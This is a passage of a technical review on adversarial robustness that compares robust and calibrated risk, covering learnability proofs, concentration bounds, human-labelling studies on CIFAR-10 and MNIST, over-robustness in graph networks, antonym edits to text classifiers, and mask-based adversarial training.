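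To illustrate their proof, suppose the strings have 100 bits and the reference is one of two 40-bit conjunctions that share no bits. Only about one string in a trillion satisfies a given conjunction, so the labels in a sample of a million examples will almost certainly all be 0, whichever conjunction is the reference. An attacker with 20 flips can turn about 81% of strings into ones that satisfy exactly one conjunction. Averaged over the two possible references, the calibrated risk of any classifier is therefore at least 0.40.

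If the attacker can flip only 5 bits, the learner can answer 0 every time. This fails only when the attacker can satisfy the reference rule, which requires 40 particular bits to be 1. Fewer than one random string in a million has five or fewer 0s among those bits. With 20 flips, the same classifier has a calibrated risk of 0.56.

The logarithm comes from the number of examples labelled 1. A polynomial sample contains enough of them to identify a rule only if the rule has at most some multiple of log n bits. The learner can infer almost nothing about longer rules from the sample, but the attacker must flip about half of a rule's bits to exploit this. If the attacker's budget grows faster than log n, it eventually allows that many flips for rules too long to identify from the sample.

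The positive result holds whenever flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor, so the data need not be uniform. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* extends the logarithmic threshold to decision lists (the rule lists discussed earlier) when each rule tests a fixed number of bits. It also shows that the number of examples needed for conjunctions grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of the budget. Parity functions are easier to learn, even though their own robust risk is 1. Under the same kind of distribution, a learner can identify them exactly from random examples, so its calibrated risk is 0 at every budget.

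For the 40-bit rules, a low robust risk does not rule out failure under attack. The classifier that always answers 0 is wrong about the original label of about one string in a trillion, and no attack can change its answer. Its robust risk is therefore about 10⁻¹² even if an attacker may flip all 100 bits. But if the user wants the label of the string received, the classifier is wrong whenever the attacker makes the string satisfy the rule.

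Some problems are hard to learn under both definitions. Gourdeau and colleagues start with a problem that no efficient algorithm can learn, copy each input bit 2k + 1 times and append the correct label as a final bit. An ordinary learner can then read the final bit, but an attacker can flip it, so a robust learner has to solve the original problem. With k flips, the attacker can't change the majority among the copies of any bit. The correct label is therefore the same for every input the attacker can reach, and the hardness result holds for both robust and calibrated risk. The obstacle is computing time, since a learner with unlimited time would need only a modest number of examples.

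### Asking the reference for labels

In the dictator example, one more label would be enough to identify the reference if the learner can ask for the correct label of a string starting 01. That label is 0 if the reference copies bit 1 and 1 if it copies bit 2.

Learning theorists call this a membership query. To learn a monotone conjunction, the learner starts from the string of all 1s, which every such rule labels 1. It sets each bit to 0 in turn, keeping the others at 1, and asks for the label, which changes only if the rule requires that bit. With 100 queries it can identify any monotone conjunction on 100-bit strings, including the 40-bit rules that a million random examples don't reveal. The classifier it learns has a calibrated risk of 0 at every budget.

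But a person may not be able to answer such queries. Baum and Lang, cited by Gourdeau and colleagues, observed that when a learning algorithm generated queries about handwritten characters, the images often looked meaningless to human labellers. One remedy is to allow queries only near training examples, where inputs are more likely to make sense.

For conjunctions on uniformly random strings, this restriction removes most of the benefit. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that the combined number of examples and local queries must still grow exponentially with the attacker's budget. A random string usually violates many conditions of a long conjunction, so almost all nearby strings are also labelled 0.

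They therefore introduce a more powerful tool, the local equivalence query. The learner submits its current classifier and a training input. It then receives either confirmation that the classifier agrees with the reference at every point within a given radius of that input, or a point within that radius where the two disagree.

The query radius has to be at least as large as the attacker's budget. Suppose the data contain only the string of all 0s, the query radius is 2 and the attacker may flip 3 bits. One possible reference labels a string 1 when its first 3 bits are all 1, and another does so when its first 4 bits are all 1. Both label every string within 2 flips as 0, so no query can distinguish them. But the attacker can change the first 3 bits to 1, which produces a string that the two references label differently.

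When the radius equals the budget, conjunctions become learnable under every distribution. The algorithm starts with the most demanding rule, as Find-S does, and drops only requirements that the reference doesn't have. Any disagreement is therefore a string that the reference labels 1 and the learner labels 0, and it reveals at least one requirement to drop. For monotone conjunctions on 100-bit strings, 7,232 examples and at most 7,332 queries are enough for a calibrated risk of at most 0.01 with 95% probability. The number of examples is the same as for Find-S, and neither number depends on the attacker's budget.

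Linear classifiers on real-valued inputs are more difficult. The learner needs at most a number of examples proportional to about the cube of the number of features, but it may need an unlimited number of queries. Even for a single boundary on a line, the answers can give points closer and closer to the reference boundary without the learner ever reaching it. Example B showed that a tiny remaining gap can leave the calibrated risk almost as high as before. Gourdeau and colleagues obtain finite limits by assuming that the attacker has limited precision, so a disagreement counts only if it fills a small region around the point.

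Answering a local equivalence query in practice would require searching the ball for a point where the classifier and the reference disagree. Gourdeau and colleagues regard this as a form of adversarial training. Montasser and colleagues use a similar oracle for robust risk, but theirs returns points whose predicted label differs from the original input's label. The classifier may be right about such a point, so training on it could reduce accuracy.

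### How a small error region comes within reach of most inputs

A learner still makes some mistakes unless it finds the reference exactly. When inputs are n uniformly random bits, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n of them can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%, as an earlier section reported. The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, by which a Hamming ball (all strings within some number of flips of a centre) has the fewest other strings close to it among all sets of the same size.

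Diochnos and colleagues apply this to the error region, the set of strings that the classifier mislabels. A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 1s on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The strings with at most about 4,884 1s make up 1% of all strings and form a ball around the string of all 0s. If these are the strings the classifier mislabels, an attacker who can flip one bit can also reach them from strings with 4,885 1s, and two flips are enough from strings with 4,886. With about 117 flips, the attacker can reach them from every string with up to 5,000 1s, which is half of all strings. With the same number of flips, the attacker can reach any other error region of the same size from at least as many strings.

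In general, for long strings, raising the error rate from μ to μ′ takes at most about

√n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2

flips. Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share μ of the probability lies. Improving the classifier helps surprisingly little. If its initial error rate is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, an attacker needs about 238 flips to reach 50%, roughly twice as many as before.

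Actual classifiers can be easier to attack than this. When the reference has 20 bits and Find-S requires all 100, Find-S has an initial error rate of about one in a million, and the formula gives about 24 flips to reach 50%. An attacker needs only 10, because turning on the 0s among the 20 reference bits is almost always enough.

No such bound applies to robust risk in general, since a constant classifier has the same robust risk at every budget.

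Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, generalise the argument to any concentrated distribution, meaning one in which nearly all inputs lie close to any set that contains half of the probability. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, then at least half of all inputs lie within a distance b of an error, for large enough b. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b from every error would make up more than half, and by concentration more than 99% of all inputs would lie within b of them. None of the errors do, so the errors would make up less than 1%. Applying concentration again shows that nearly all inputs lie within about 2b of an error.

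This covers normal distributions, points spread evenly over a sphere, and inputs whose n components are independent of one another. In the last case, changing on the order of √n components is enough to turn nearly every input into an error.

Photographs don't fit these assumptions well. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so they are far from independent, and strong dependence can eliminate concentration. For example, if half of the data are strings of n 0s and the other half are strings of n 1s, it takes n flips to get from one half to the other. The bounds for independent components also measure an attack by the number of components it changes, whereas the usual image attacks change every pixel slightly.

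Diochnos and colleagues say that their results don't cover image distributions, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether images are concentrated. Both papers mention an indirect route that Fawzi and colleagues suggested. If a smooth generator produces the images from normally distributed noise, a small change to the noise causes only a small change to the image, so a similar bound might apply. The bound would be less useful for a less smooth generator, which can turn a small change to the noise into a large change to the image.

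The worst-case calculation based on concentration also doesn't use the labels. It considers every error region of a given size, including regions where no competent classifier would make mistakes. Zhang and Evans (2021) found in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that the errors of leading image classifiers fall disproportionately on images that people are unsure how to label. They therefore consider only error regions with enough label uncertainty. Excluding the other regions can only lower the estimated maximum robustness at a given error rate. But the estimate then depends heavily on ambiguous images, for which human labels are least reliable as a reference.

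## Experiments that compare robust models with a reference

Robust risk and calibrated risk can differ by at most P(M), the probability that the reference label changes somewhere in the ball around a random input, so the choice of definition hardly matters when P(M) is close to zero. P(M) seems to be at least a few per cent for small colour photographs at the usual perturbation budget. For handwritten digits, perturbations within the largest budget in common tests can change the reference label of most images.

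### Photographs at the usual budgets

Yang and colleagues measured distances between pairs of images and found that the classes of CIFAR-10 lie far more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, show that a blend of several images from one class can lie much closer to an image from another. For each training image, they took its nearest neighbours in another class (3,072 of them for CIFAR-10, one for each colour value in an image) and found the weighted average of those neighbours that lies closest to the image. They call the smallest such distance in the dataset R*, and they expect training against perturbations larger than R* to introduce wrong labels.

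| Dataset | Half the smallest Euclidean distance between classes | R* |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

R* is the tighter limit only for the two colour datasets. The SVHN row is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 1.003 and 0.525.

In CIFAR-10, 132 blends lay within 1.375 of the original image. Kienitz and colleagues inspected these blends without outside raters and judged most of them to be heavily blurred versions of the original with no recognisable object. So the label usually changes from a class such as "cat" to no class at all. The blends come from at most 132 of the 50,000 training images, or less than 0.3%, so they are weak evidence about a typical image.

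With a pixel-wise budget of 8/255, an attacker can exceed R* by changing 340 of an image's 1,024 pixels. But the label changes only if the attacker also moves the image in the direction of a blend.

Robust networks usually kept the original label on these blends. The paper prints results for four network designs. The robust versions kept the label on 79% to 94% of the 132 blends, compared with 50% to 62% for the same designs after ordinary training. Three of the four robust versions were also much less confident when they kept the label, which is sensible if the picture shows nothing clear.

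Asking people is a more direct test. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that correctly classified 93.68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 73.71% after an attack with a budget of 8/255, the latter a record at the time. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people also classified the originals.

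On average, the people gave the original label for about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. For about 284 of those (39%), most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

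Robust risk counts all 284 as errors, although the network agrees with people about what the altered pictures show. But 1,902 of the 2,629 images were still valid, so most of the network's failures were genuine. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. The adjusted figure still isn't an estimate of calibrated risk, because the labellers saw only one attacked version of each image, and the network may disagree with people elsewhere in the same ball.

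The 7.3% could be too high as an estimate of P(M) because many of the pictures were hard to begin with. The network mislabelled 632 test images without any attack, and the people mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals they saw. The estimate could also be too low because nobody relabelled the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, which would include any invariance errors the attack produced. The attack was also designed to change the network's answer, so a search for perturbations that change people's answers might find many more.

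Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to training runs of different sizes. The curves predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much computing power is used. If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The match suggests that invalid images cause the plateau, but it may be partly luck, because attacks designed against a network at the plateau could make more or fewer images invalid.

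According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that small Euclidean perturbations of ImageNet photographs can make people name the wrong object, and that this works better when the attacked network has had robust training. Elsayed and colleagues had fooled people in 2018 with attacks on ordinary networks, but only when people had limited time to look. Attacks on robust networks probably work better on people because these networks ignore noise, so an attacker has to add something that resembles an object. If so, robust risk becomes less informative as networks improve, because more of the images that fool them will also change people's answers.

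Larger perturbation budgets make the problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues note that pixel-wise changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people in the CIFAR-10 user studies by Sharif and colleagues. They also cite a result in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. They point out that some researchers have nevertheless trained CIFAR-10 networks to resist changes of 32/255.

### Turning one digit into another

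To find invariance errors, a researcher has to change an input so that its correct label changes, then check whether the classifier's prediction changes too. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) did this for MNIST in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and the same five researchers extended the work in Tramèr and colleagues (2020). One of their attacks, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, works as follows when it starts from an 8.

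1. Take the training images of all other digits and make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it or resizing it. A 3 normally remains a 3 under these changes.
2. Choose the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the researchers' illustration, this is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than half of the brightness range, and group them into clusters. Some clusters turn the 8 into a 3, and others are irrelevant differences in stroke or position.
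4. Copy the clusters onto the 8 in every possible combination, and use a generative model to score how plausible each result is as a 3. This step halves the number of changed pixels on average.

The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

The pixel-wise attack is simpler. It picks a digit that resembles the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves every pixel's value towards its value in that digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4. Neither attack uses a classifier, so the researchers could test every model on the same human-labelled images.

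Tramèr and colleagues applied each attack to 100 random test images. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the perturbation budget. Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original.

| Attack | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
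|---|---|---|
| Few changed pixels | 55% | not reported |
| Pixel-wise, budget 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Pixel-wise, budget 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of people agreed on the other two.

The figure of 55% doesn't fit the other counts in the 2020 paper. The paper reports that people agreed on a new label for 55 images, agreed on the original label for 34 and reached no consensus on 18, which adds up to 107 rather than 100. The 2019 text gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. It also gives 14 changed labels for the pixel-wise attack at 0.3, while its table gives 21%. The higher figures may include every image whose most common answer had changed, since the researchers used that looser rule to choose images for testing the models.

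Each image also received few judgements. The 40 people made 2,000 judgements across at least 350 altered images, or fewer than six per image on average, so one person's answer could decide whether an image passed the 70% rule.

Even so, a few odd answers cannot explain the result for the hand-made images at a budget of 0.4. People changed their label for 44 of 50 random digits, so P(M) at this budget is probably at least 0.76, allowing for the small sample. The automated attack at the same budget produced such changes for only 37%. An automated search can therefore miss more than half of the images whose label could change, so the figures for photographs may also be too low.

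### How robust models label the altered digits

The next table gives two measurements for each model. "Robust" is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under an ordinary attack. "Agrees" is the share of label-changed images to which the model gives the new label people chose. The first pair of columns covers attacks that change about 25 pixels.

| Model | Robust, 25 pixels | Agrees | Robust, 0.3 | Agrees | Robust, 0.4 | Agrees |
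|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Sparse-Fourier defence | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| ABS (uses a generative model of each digit) | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary ABS (first makes each pixel black or white) | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, pixel-wise 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean 2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

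More robust models tended to agree with people less often. At a budget of 0.3, the two models that resist ordinary attacks well gave the new label to none of the 21 changed images, while the undefended network gave it to 7. This trend was weaker for attacks that change only a few pixels, where binary ABS was the most robust model but agreed with people more often than two of the other defences.

The six models differ in many ways besides robustness, so a second experiment is more convincing. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with the same design against pixel-wise budgets from 0 to 0.4. Larger training budgets led to lower agreement with people, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less than an undefended one. Training also reduced agreement on perturbations too large for it to give much protection. A network trained at 0.2 classified only 6% of images correctly under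 an ordinary attack at 0.3, yet on images altered by 0.3 or more it agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

The earlier results of Jacobsen and colleagues are a reason not to rely on the comparison with a single undefended network, because the choice of network seems to matter a great deal. Their undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the images with few changed pixels, slightly less than two of the robust models, and on none of the images altered by 0.3. The undefended network in the 2020 paper agreed with people on 80% and 33% of these images, respectively, although the robust models' results on the images with few changed pixels were the same in both papers.

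The "agrees" columns cover only images for which people changed their label, so they don't estimate calibrated risk over all inputs. A model that keeps the original label does badly on these images but is correct on the 63 of 100 for which people kept the original label under the automated attack at 0.4. The undefended network has the best agreement in the table, but an ordinary attack makes it misclassify every image. People can probably read most of those attacked digits, though nobody checked, so the network's calibrated risk is probably close to 1.

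These results still give a lower bound on calibrated risk, because an input counts towards it if the network and the reference disagree at even one point in the input's ball. At a budget of 0.3, people changed their label for 21 of 100 random images, and the network trained at 0.3 disagreed with them on all 21. Its calibrated risk is therefore at least about 0.21, subject to sampling error, although its measured robust risk is 0.08.

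The difference is much larger for a network with a certificate. Zhang and colleagues proved that their network keeps the correct original label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any pixel-wise change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 automatically altered images at that budget, whether or not people thought the label had changed. It gave the original label to 96% of them but agreed with people on only 63% (the Tramèr paper's introduction says 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 images altered by hand.

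The network's robust risk is therefore at most 0.13, while its calibrated risk, estimated from the hand-made images, is about 0.88 or more. We could have predicted much of this without running the network, because the two risks must add up to at least P(M). If P(M) is 0.88, a robust risk of 0.13 leaves a calibrated risk of at least 0.75. The certificate is mathematically correct, but at this budget it mostly guarantees that the network will keep a label that people would change.

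### Why training can produce too much robustness

A network can ignore changes that matter to people and still score well on ordinary test images. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that first turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This classifier resists most small changes in brightness. But a grey stroke just below the threshold disappears, so a picture that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1 before the classifier labels it. Ordinary MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so the problem rarely shows up on the test set.

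Tramèr and colleagues construct a task in which this problem is as bad as possible. The correct label is the sign of one feature, which is always −0.5 or 0.5. A second feature is always −1 or 1. In general it is almost unrelated to the label, but in the cleaned-up dataset it matches the label, for example, about 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature is then about 95% accurate, and an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.99 can't change its answer. But the attacker can always reverse the sign of the first feature, which changes the correct label. Ignoring noise in the labels, the classifier's robust risk is about 0.05 and its calibrated risk is 1.

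They think MNIST contains features like this. For example, the number of bright pixels should be a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and it remains one under pixel-wise changes of 0.4. The dataset also contains only centred and straightened digits, so even an unlimited supply of such data might not include the altered images that would reveal the mistake.

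### Graphs with a known generating rule

With artificial data, researchers can compute the reference instead of asking people. Jacobsen and colleagues used two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and had a classifier predict which sphere a point lies on. The classifier did not use 10 of the 500 coordinates but was still almost perfectly accurate. An attacker can stretch those 10 coordinates until a point from the inner sphere lies on the outer one, without changing the classifier's answer. For a point on the outer sphere, the attacker can shrink the other 490 coordinates and stretch those 10, which keeps the point on the outer sphere but changes the classifier's answer. Testing for only one of these errors would have made the classifier look robust on one of the two spheres.

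*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to graphs, where people can't easily inspect the data. A graph consists of nodes connected by edges, and the task is to predict a node's class from its own features and its neighbours. The artificial graphs had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Any two nodes were connected with probability 0.63% if they were in the same class and 0.15% if they were not. Because these probabilities are known, the researchers could compute the Bayes-optimal label of a new node before and after an attacker changed its edges.

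A few edges are enough to change this label. Each neighbour from a class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by about 4.2 (0.63 divided by 0.15). If a node has three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, the odds from its neighbours alone are about 18 to 1 in favour of its own class. If an attacker connects it to three more nodes from the other class, the odds become about 4 to 1 against.

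The table shows how often the reference label changed when the attacker connected a node to nodes of the other class. The columns differ in how informative a node's own features are, measured by how accurately the best classifier could label nodes from those features alone.

| Edges added | Features 59% accurate | 68% | 93% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
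| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 73.0% | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as the node already has | 60.0% | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than it already has | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Gosch and colleagues call these figures lower limits. But they also prove that no other attack on the edges can alter the reference label with fewer changes, so the figures should be close to P(M). Common tests of graph networks allow budgets of this size, and often larger.

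The researchers call a network "over-robust" at a node if it makes an invariance error there, keeping its answer after the reference label has changed. They then measure how much of a network's apparent robustness is over-robustness. If a network keeps its answer through four edge changes but the reference label changes at the third, only the first two changes count as robustness, so half of the apparent robustness is over-robustness.

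A graph convolutional network is a standard design that averages information from neighbouring nodes. In the setting of the table's first column, with a budget equal to the node's number of edges, 30.3% of its measured robustness was over-robustness. Combining the network with label propagation, which spreads the known labels of training nodes along the edges, lowered this share to 20.9% without reducing accuracy.

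These percentages depend heavily on the attack. The 30.3% figure comes from a weak attack that connects the node to nodes of the other class with similar features. The figure fell to 11.4% with Nettack, a stronger attack, because stronger attacks more often change the network's answer before the reference label changes. Gosch and colleagues also found that the networks' robustness ranking under strong attacks was the same with or without the reference, while under weak attacks the two rankings could be quite different. So a developer who only wants to choose the most robust of several graph networks may not need the reference if the attack is strong.

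Nobody has such a reference for real graphs. On Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the graph convolutional network's prediction for a paper with a single link typically stayed the same through more than ten edge changes. On the artificial graphs, the correct label would usually have changed after far fewer. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that over-robustness explains this, but they can't test it directly.

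Over-robustness isn't always a fault, either. Suppose the nodes are accounts on a payment site, classified as "honest" or "fraudulent". If a fraudster pays honest users to link to a fraudulent account, the account is still fraudulent, and a network that keeps its answer is right. The Bayes-optimal rule changes its answer because it treats the new links as if they had arisen in the usual way. This is another case where the user wants the original label of a corrupted input, so robust risk suits it better.

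### Text edits that reverse the meaning

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same conflict in language models on two tasks. In MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from Quora ask the same thing.

One attack replaces any number of words with synonyms, which should leave the correct answer unchanged, and succeeds if the model's answer changes. The other replaces a single word with its opposite, which should change the correct answer, and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same. For example, after the researchers changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of two questions about analogue and digital systems, the model still classified the questions as duplicates with 97.6% confidence.

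The experiment compared ordinary training with two defences against synonym attacks. SAFER randomly swaps synonyms during training, and A2T is a form of adversarial training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model and task | Synonym attack: ordinary / A2T / SAFER | Antonym attack: ordinary / A2T / SAFER |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 37% / 22% / 11% | 57% / 57% / 63% |
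| RoBERTa, MNLI | 31% / 20% / 10% | 56% / 57% / 67% |
| BERT, QQP | 21% / 15% / 5% | 45% / 36% / 50% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 19% / 13% / 5% | 41% / 42% / 46% |

SAFER made antonym attacks 5 to 11 percentage points more successful in all four cases and hardly changed ordinary accuracy. Smaller training batches strengthened both effects. A2T also protected the models against synonym attacks, though less well, but it hardly changed the success of antonym attacks in three cases and lowered it in the fourth. The conflict may therefore come from how SAFER trains a model rather than from resistance to synonyms in general. When Chen and colleagues reversed meanings by adding or removing "not", they found a conflict on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

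Nobody checked whether the antonyms changed the correct answers, either, and Chen and colleagues give an example in which they don't. If a speaker says that the weather is great and we should go out and have fun, it follows that the speaker wants some outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect this, because the speaker still says we should go out. A model that keeps its answer here is right, but the test counts it as fooled. The researchers reduced the risk by leaving out MNLI pairs labelled "neutral" and QQP pairs that weren't duplicates, and they believe that most of the remaining edits did change the correct answer.

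BERT and RoBERTa are also small by today's standards and learned each task from labelled examples. Current language models are usually given instructions instead, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

### How far each kind of reference can be trusted

The MNIST experiments show that it is risky to assume an edit has changed the correct label. The automated attacks tried to turn every image into a different digit, and a generative model had screened the versions with few changed pixels, yet people confirmed the change for only 55%, 21% and 37% of images. If antonym edits failed even half as often, many of the successes counted in the table above would be correct answers. The comparison between training methods might still hold, since all the models faced the same kind of edit, but the success rates would mean little.

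Human labels don't depend on that assumption, but these experiments collected few of them. The three people who labelled images in the CIFAR-10 study were on the research team and knew the study's purpose, and the MNIST study had only a few answers for each altered image. There are enough labels to show that labels change and that a certified network can be wrong about most of the digits in a sample, but too few to tell whether models differ by a few percentage points.

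The result can also depend on how the researchers combine the answers. In the CIFAR-10 study, one confident person was enough to make an image valid. The 70% rule from the MNIST study would have required at least three of the four labellers to agree on a label, so more of the 2,629 images would probably have counted as ambiguous.

A computed reference has neither problem. Gosch and colleagues could label any number of altered graphs without disagreement between raters, so they could measure how much of a network's robustness was excessive. But their percentages describe artificial graphs with two classes and known edge probabilities. Applying them to citation or social networks requires assuming that the real data behave similarly, and there is no reference to check that against.

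Using another model as the reference is inexpensive, but the CIFAR-10 study shows that the model can mislabel attacked images. GPT-4 failed to give the original label for 1,469 of the 2,629 attacked images, while the average person failed on about 950. If GPT-4 had been the only reference, more than half of the network's failures would have looked like images whose label had changed, though some would have been GPT-4's mistakes. A perturbation that fools one network often fools others, so the reference may make the same error as the classifier, and that error would then count as agreement.

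## Training a classifier towards the reference

People can label a few hundred perturbed images to test a finished network, but training for 110 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 creates 5.5 million, too many to label by hand. Ordinary adversarial training therefore gives each perturbed image the label of its original. Several researchers have looked for a better substitute for the reference, and most of them use the predictions of a network that was itself trained on these copied labels.

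### Adversarial training and the wrong labels it creates

Adversarial training looks for the worst point in the ball around each training input, then adjusts the classifier to do better there. In symbols, it minimises

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over x′ ∈ B(x, ε)

Here E is the average over training inputs, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label y. If a network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a frog, the loss is 0.11. If an attack lowers that probability to 0.2, the loss rises to 1.61.

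The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step changes every colour value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues train with 10 steps of 2/255 inside a ball of radius 8/255.

Example B, with its reference boundary at 0 and a budget of 0.5, shows how this produces wrong labels. If the classifier's score rises with x, the attack moves every positive input down by 0.5 and every negative input up by 0.5. The input 0.1 becomes −0.4 but keeps the label "positive", although the reference labels −0.4 negative. A tenth of all perturbed examples get a wrong label this way. They all lie within 0.5 of the boundary and make up half of the perturbed examples there, so the perturbed examples in that band give the classifier no information about where in it the boundary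 lies.

An attack can produce a wrong label only if the reference label changes somewhere in the ball, so with noise-free data the share of wrong labels is at most P(M).

Huang and colleagues split the training loss into a part from points where the oracle keeps the label y and a part from points where it doesn't, and they attribute the drop in accuracy to the second part. Their formula adds the two parts, but the maximum over the whole ball is the larger of the two. This slip doesn't affect their main point, because training still uses a wrong label whenever the worst point lies across the oracle's boundary.

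Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that copied labels can be wrong even if the most likely label stays the same. Suppose a perturbation makes clear pictures of cats slightly ambiguous, so that each has a 10% chance of showing something else. Labelling them all "cat" then mislabels about 10% of them. Calibrated risk would not reflect this change because it compares single labels.

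Dong and colleagues draw their evidence from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall if adversarial training goes on too long. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, kept the attacked versions fixed, and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted when the attack budget was 16/255, but random noise with a radius of 80/255 caused no overfitting. This fits their explanation, but the experiment doesn't measure how many labels the attack made wrong, and attacks differ from random noise in other ways.

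Larger budgets should make the problem worse. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, show an image of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack with a budget of 16/255, while training still uses the label "frog". When they doubled the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.1% to 64.9%, which they attribute to conflicting labels.

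Wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation. TRADES, the method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), trains a network to give similar predictions for an image and its attacked version. Doubling its training budget lowered both ordinary accuracy, from 80.5% to 75.3%, and accuracy under an attack at 16/255, from 19.3% to 10.1%. The attack test counts the original label as correct, so a network that had learned to keep its original answer should have done better on it.

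### Weakening the perturbation with a mask

Huang and colleagues would ideally restrict the attack to points where the oracle keeps the original label. Their objective is to minimise

E[ φ(f(x)·y) + max φ(f(x′)·y) ], with the maximum over x′ ∈ B(x, ε) where g(x′) = y

Here the labels are −1 and 1, f outputs a score, and φ is a surrogate loss. In example B, the attack on 0.1 would stop at 0 instead of continuing to −0.4, so the copied label would stay correct.

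This objective penalises sensitivity errors. It doesn't penalise invariance errors, because it leaves out every point where the reference label changes.

Since the oracle is unknown, Huang and colleagues run an ordinary attack and then weaken it. A second neural network takes the image and the perturbation δ and produces a mask m, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for each colour value. The "calibrated adversarial example" is

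x_cal = x + m ⊙ δ

where ⊙ means that each change is multiplied by its own mask value. A mask value of 0.2 keeps a fifth of the change. Some other methods shrink the whole perturbation for an image, but a mask can remove changes in one part of the picture and keep them elsewhere.

Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier minimises

L(f(x), y)·(1 − p) + β·KL(P(x_cal) ‖ P(x))

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label of the unattacked image, and P stands for its probabilities for all the labels. The factor 1 − p concentrates training on difficult images. At p = 0.95 the first term is only 0.003, while at p = 0.3 it is 0.84. The KL divergence in the second term is 0 if two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge, so this term penalises changes in the prediction between x and x_cal.

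The mask network minimises

KL(P(x_cal) ‖ P(x′)) + β₁·L(f(x_cal), y)

where x′ is the fully attacked image. The first term favours masks that preserve the effect of the attack. The second favours masks that lead the classifier to give the original label. Huang and colleagues want the oracle to give x_cal the label y, but this term checks only whether the classifier does.

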